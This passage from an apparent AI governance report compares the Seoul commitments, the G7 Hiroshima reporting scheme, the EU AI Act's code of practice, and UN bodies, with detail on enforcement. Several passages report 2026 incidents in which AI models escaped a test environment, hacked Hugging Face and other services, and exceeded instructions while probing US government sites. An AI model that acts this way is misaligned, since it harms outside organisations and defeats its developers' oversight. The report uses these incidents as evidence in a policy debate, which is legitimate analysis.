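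Anyone can check the finding on pauses by comparing the old and new versions of a policy, so it depends less on the institute's views. Stelling and colleagues, working from earlier versions, also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Such unexplained changes are a problem under the Seoul text even where the new policy is defensible.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

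Within weeks of the index, OpenAI paused some of its training in response to an incident in July, when its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause on 18 August. The company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, were still on hold.

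The next pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates it from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Condon's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, instead places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, but they gathered only public information.

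OpenAI's pauses are evidence in favour of voluntary restraint, because no Seoul body ordered them and the company had reportedly weakened its written pledge. They are weaker evidence that the Seoul mechanism works, because OpenAI was reacting to incidents that had already happened, and a threshold is supposed to stop a company before then. OpenAI also set its own condition for resuming, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and outsiders had no agreed test for whether the company had met that condition.

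Since then OpenAI has moved towards more outside scrutiny. During the September pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In November it began letting METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The Seoul commitments require companies only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in such assessments, so other signatories don't have to do the same.

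### Mistral under three schemes

The Future of Life Institute also recorded which companies took part in the Seoul, Hiroshima and EU schemes. Seven of its nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Their position on 3 June 2026 was as follows:

| Seoul signatory | Safety framework | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Filed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Published | Filed | Signed |
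| Google DeepMind | Published | Filed | Signed |
| Meta | Published | None | Declined |
| xAI | Published | None | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Z.ai | Not published | None | No public position |
| Mistral | Not published | None | Signed |

Mistral, a French developer, shows that signing the Seoul commitments can be weak evidence of compliance. It was one of the original 16 signatories, so it was due to have a safety framework by February 2025. METR still listed it among the companies without one in December 2025, and the institute found none in June 2026. In August 2026 Mistral released a safety tool. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes it as a small open model that checks text and images against a policy written in plain language. Other developers may find it useful, but a content filter doesn't commit Mistral to any risk threshold for its own models.

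Mistral also hadn't filed a report under the Hiroshima scheme by the end of November 2026, although according to the OECD it had pledged in May to do so. That pledge had no deadline, so Mistral may still keep it, but the company missed the deadline for its Seoul commitment.

Compliance with the EU code is harder to assess from outside. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework for models that pose systemic risks. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a document that the public can't read, which wouldn't meet the Seoul promise to publish.

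Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. It releases its models' weights so businesses can adapt the models and add the safety controls they need, and it sees independent scrutiny of open models as a check on a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, especially those that reward control over a model after release. But it doesn't explain the missing framework, because the Seoul text makes no exception for open models. Mistral can't recall weights once others have downloaded them, so a threshold applied before release matters more for its models than for those a developer can switch off.

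## Ties to EU law, the Global Partnership on AI and the UN, and the dispute over voluntary rules

The EU code of practice that Mistral signed is also voluntary, but the requirements it covers are legally binding. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies whose models pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, must also assess and reduce those risks. These requirements apply whether or not a company signs the code. Companies that sign use the code as an officially accepted way to show that they comply.

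### How a signature counts towards compliance

Independent experts drafted the code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that companies can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance.

Signing the code mainly gives companies a lighter burden of proof. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, so the code is the practical standard even for companies that reject it. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

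Meta, the best-known of those, refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only part of the code and must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The list is shorter than in August 2025, when it had about 26 names, and signatories may withdraw at any time, but all the large developers Euronews named then are still on it.

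The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Its steps are much the same as those in the Seoul commitments, from writing a safety framework to putting safeguards in place. A signatory must then send a report on each model it releases to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model against theft, make particular people responsible for each risk, and report serious incidents.

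### What the AI Office can demand

For the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three, which the office can use in sequence:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and even its source code.
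3. It can require a company to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the EU market.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The Commission also has a less conspicuous power that may matter more for the comparison with Hiroshima and Seoul. If a company under scrutiny offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. A promise that would be non-binding at a summit then becomes enforceable, on terms the company proposed. Christoph warns that the procedure could also produce vague assurances, and he doubts that the office has enough staff for its job.

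The EU changed other parts of the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main amendments. Rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The package kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

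### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission has to send a second, stronger request before it can impose a fine.

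The office soon faced a harder case after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, but a model under test can do damage in Europe even if it is not yet on any market.

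Under the EU AI Act, companies must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, but the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents of this kind may not be.

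*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. That is slow for anyone who hoped for quick penalties, but the Commission's powers were less than four months old. Christoph points out that its early cases against large online platforms under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year either.

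### The same duties under Hiroshima and EU rules

The Hiroshima code and the EU rules cover many of the same subjects. They differ in how precise the duties are, who receives the information and what a company risks by failing to meet them.

| Subject | Hiroshima code | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Developers should deal with them and share information; no deadline | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
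| Model documentation | A public report on each significant new release | Detailed documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model; much of it stays private |
| Training data | Openness is one measure that developers "could" take | A public summary of the content used for training |
| Failure to comply | No penalty in the code; the OECD may remove a company from its display page | Orders, withdrawal from the EU market, or a fine |

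The EU code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A Hiroshima report describes how a company handles incidents in general, and the company may not file another for a year. A customer can use the report to check whether a supplier has a procedure, but a government trying to contain an attack needs the facts within days.

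The Hiroshima code has one advantage in documentation, since anyone can read the reports. The EU code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to deal with systemic risks. Journalists and academics may therefore learn more about some companies from vague Hiroshima reports than from EU documents they can't see.

EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Euractiv found that many had published little or nothing before the Commission began asking in August, although most of these companies had been under the duty for a year. Ignoring it carried a real risk only after the AI Office gained its powers.

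A company can't satisfy EU law just by filing a report with the OECD. On its list of reports, the OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company may still be able to reuse much of the work, since both schemes need material on its testing, governance and security, though the AI Office can also ask for the evidence behind a company's descriptions. The OECD (2026) says it aligned version 2.0 with widely used approaches to risk management.

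### The Global Partnership on AI and the countries left out

The OECD shares the job of promoting Hiroshima reports with the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership began in 2020 as a separate body of governments and experts. In July 2024 its members agreed in New Delhi to combine it with the OECD's work on AI, and the OECD's staff now support it. Countries outside the OECD take part as equals. One of them, Singapore, co-chaired the partnership's council with South Korea in February 2026.

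At that meeting, held alongside the New Delhi summit, ministers made the Hiroshima reporting scheme one of the partnership's key projects. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) records that they want the scheme to be easier to use, cover more and have more participants. They also plan to add open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue. The partnership can therefore improve the scheme and recruit companies to it, but it has no authority to check their answers.

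Governments can support the Hiroshima process more loosely through the Friends Group, which Japan launched on 2 May 2024. Habuka and Socol de la Osa report that it began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. By March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, it had 66 members and a "Partners' Community" of 38 companies, international organisations and non-profit groups.

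However, a government's support doesn't make its companies eligible to report. When the Friends Group had 58 members, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 whose organisations could not report: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The number is slightly uncertain because Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus are in the EU, which adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and this may or may not be enough to make their organisations eligible. Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD, so their exclusion may be temporary.

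Version 2.0 does not appear to have changed the rule. The OECD still required organisations in the pilot to come from an eligible jurisdiction, and its announcement of the finished version did not mention extending eligibility to more countries. No organisation from any of the 13 had filed by 19 November 2026.

The exclusion affects frontier developers as well as small firms. Two of the Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, can't file a Hiroshima report because they are from the United Arab Emirates, although a South Korean school can. The Chinese companies that signed at Seoul can't file either, because China meets none of the conditions. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the scheme to every Friends Group member. That would add little work for the OECD, since it doesn't verify the substance of reports, but Chinese companies would still be excluded.

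### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN's broader membership gives it a major advantage over the G7. All 193 member states can take part in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution in August 2025.

The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects and summarise it each year, but they do not prescribe policies and have no mandate to inspect companies. At the Dialogue, governments discuss the panel's work and their own experience, and companies, academics and civil society groups also take part. Neither body deals with military AI or can give orders to governments or companies.

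Countries such as Kenya and Vietnam help set the agenda at the UN from the beginning, whereas members of the Friends Group endorse texts that the G7 has already written. China also participates fully in the UN process, and any agreement on the most capable models would be incomplete without China.

The UN's 193 member governments rarely agree on anything specific, whereas the G7, a handful of fairly similar democracies, produced an 11-action code within about five months. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members, even though the panel can only give advice. A universal version of the Hiroshima code would probably be more like the New Delhi declaration, which has many signatories but imposes few duties.

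Virkkunen says the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face hack cross borders, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. EU officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will make the United States more willing to agree to such rules. The elections changed Congress but not the president, so it is too early to count on that.

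### The dispute over voluntary rules

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, belongs to the Hiroshima process's Partners' Community and has praised the process as "critical progress". But in a June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, it argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, prohibit AI that violates human rights, and require the termination of systems that evade human control. It also wants G7 countries to ratify the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI.

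The EU's experience supports the case for binding rules. Once the AI Office had its powers, it sent formal questions to companies that had published little about their training data, and those companies can't decline to answer indefinitely. No one running the Hiroshima scheme can require answers from Meta, which has never filed a report.

CAIDP's remedies are less certain to work. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, which binds the states that ratify it but not companies. Each state may apply the treaty's obligations directly to private developers or deal with those developers through other measures, and activities that protect national security are exempt. Ratification would give citizens a stronger basis for demanding protection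 from their governments, but it would not create an AI Office with power to inspect models.

The incidents of 2026 showed a more serious gap, which a duty to shut down systems that evade control would address. The AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the market, but that helps little if the model escaped from a laboratory before its release. A government creating such a duty would have to explicitly include models that companies use or test internally.

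Enforcing the law also depends on someone being able to check compliance. Three European non-profit groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises. They want full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. But they note that the most demanding EU duties still rely on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. EU law and the Hiroshima scheme therefore differ less on verification than they appear to. The AI Office has the right to verify companies' claims, while the OECD has chosen not to, but without enough evaluators the AI Office will often have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

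Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, took a position at Seoul that is easier to reconcile with the voluntary schemes. He welcomed the companies' commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The EU code comes close to this combination. Companies helped to shape it and choose whether to sign, and the law deals with those that refuse or fall short. But one jurisdiction acting alone has limited reach, because a developer can keep a model out of the EU and release it elsewhere.

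Another criticism, made in a 2025 paper, is that the Hiroshima texts never mention gender. The code does tell developers to look for bias and discrimination in general, which can cover sexism, but a company deciding what to test may not think of it. Binding texts have been more specific. The Council of Europe convention names gender equality, and the EU's 2026 amendments prohibit AI systems that generate sexually explicit content of people without their consent, a form of abuse aimed mostly at women. The G7 could fix the omission by adding a sentence, but companies would still decide whether to act on it.

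On the other side, the legal scholar Kyoko Yoshinaga defends Japan's mix of soft and hard law. The case for such a mix is that governments should reserve binding rules for harms they understand well, often through existing laws such as those on privacy or product safety, and use guidance where the technology changes too fast for legislation. There is some evidence for this. The OECD added questions about AI agents to its form within 16 months of launching it, while the EU is still working out whether its Act covers an agent that escapes from a test.

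But the EU code can change too. The AI Office must review it at least every two years and may propose updates sooner, while the duties in the Act stay in force. Flexibility is a good reason to put technical detail in a code, but a weaker reason to have no law behind it. Combining voluntary rules with binding law also works only where the law covers the danger in question. Existing Japanese laws can deal with a product that injures someone or a company that leaks personal data, but they were not written to govern whether a developer should train a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

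Habuka and Socol de la Osa seek a compromise between the two camps. They propose developing the Hiroshima code into a common framework that countries with different legal systems could build on, so that companies face compatible requirements across countries. The EU has shown that a voluntary code can be tied to legal obligations, since a regulator there already accepts adherence to one as a way to demonstrate compliance. A G7 government could do something similar with the Hiroshima code, or take the smaller step that Bogen and colleagues suggest and favour companies with good reports when it buys AI systems.

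The Hiroshima reports are still too loose for that purpose, though. The AI Office can accept the EU code because its duties are fairly exact and the office can investigate companies that claim to follow them. If a government gave legal credit for an unverified Hiroshima report, it would reward companies for describing their safety work well. The G7 would first need to agree on minimum answers for developers of the most advanced models and on someone to check them. Some companies would probably then leave the scheme, most likely those with the most to hide, which is an argument for making the requirement compulsory for them.
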